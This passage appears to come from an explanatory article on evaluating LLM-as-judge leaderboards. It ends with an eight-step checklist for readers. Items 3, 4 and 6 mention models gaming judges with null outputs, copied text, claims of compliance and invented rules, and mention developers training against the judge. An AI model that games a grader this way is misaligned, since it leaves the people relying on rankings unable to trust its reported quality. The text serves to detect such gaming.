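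Each of these changes could have made the judge accept more bad answers, so the team also tested the evaluators on a synthetic set of severe failures. All 21 evaluators caught every failure. The test doesn't cover milder failures, which softer rubrics and unanimous votes are more likely to let through. A benchmark owner could run the same kind of test with null models, copied text and ordinary wrong answers, and publish the results for each.

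### A checklist for reading a leaderboard

The checks below start with those that need only the leaderboard's documentation and end with those that need new human labels.

1. Read what earns a point. If the leaderboard measures faithfulness or user preference and the decision depends on correctness, use a different one.
2. Find out how many answers have no score and what happens to them. Recalculate each average with the missing scores set to the lowest and then the highest value. If the order changes, the ranking isn't settled.
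3. Look for the score of a null model under the current judge and prompt. If it comes near those of real models, don't use the ranking. If nobody has published one, treat the leaderboard as open to manipulation.
4. Check whether the developer trained or selected the model using this judge or a related one. If so, give little weight to a high score unless a different kind of check confirms it.
5. Compare the raw score with the length-controlled one. If they put two models in different orders, read both models' answers to the same prompts.
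6. Read at least 20 answers from the leading model that received top marks. Look for copied text, claims of compliance, invented rules and missing answers.
7. Calculate the break-even false-positive rate for the lead. Ignore leads that a difference of a few points in the judge's error rate would erase.
8. For an expensive or risky decision, have people label random samples of answers from the two or three best models, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Correct each model's score with its own error rates, and choose between the models only if the gap is larger than the remaining uncertainty.
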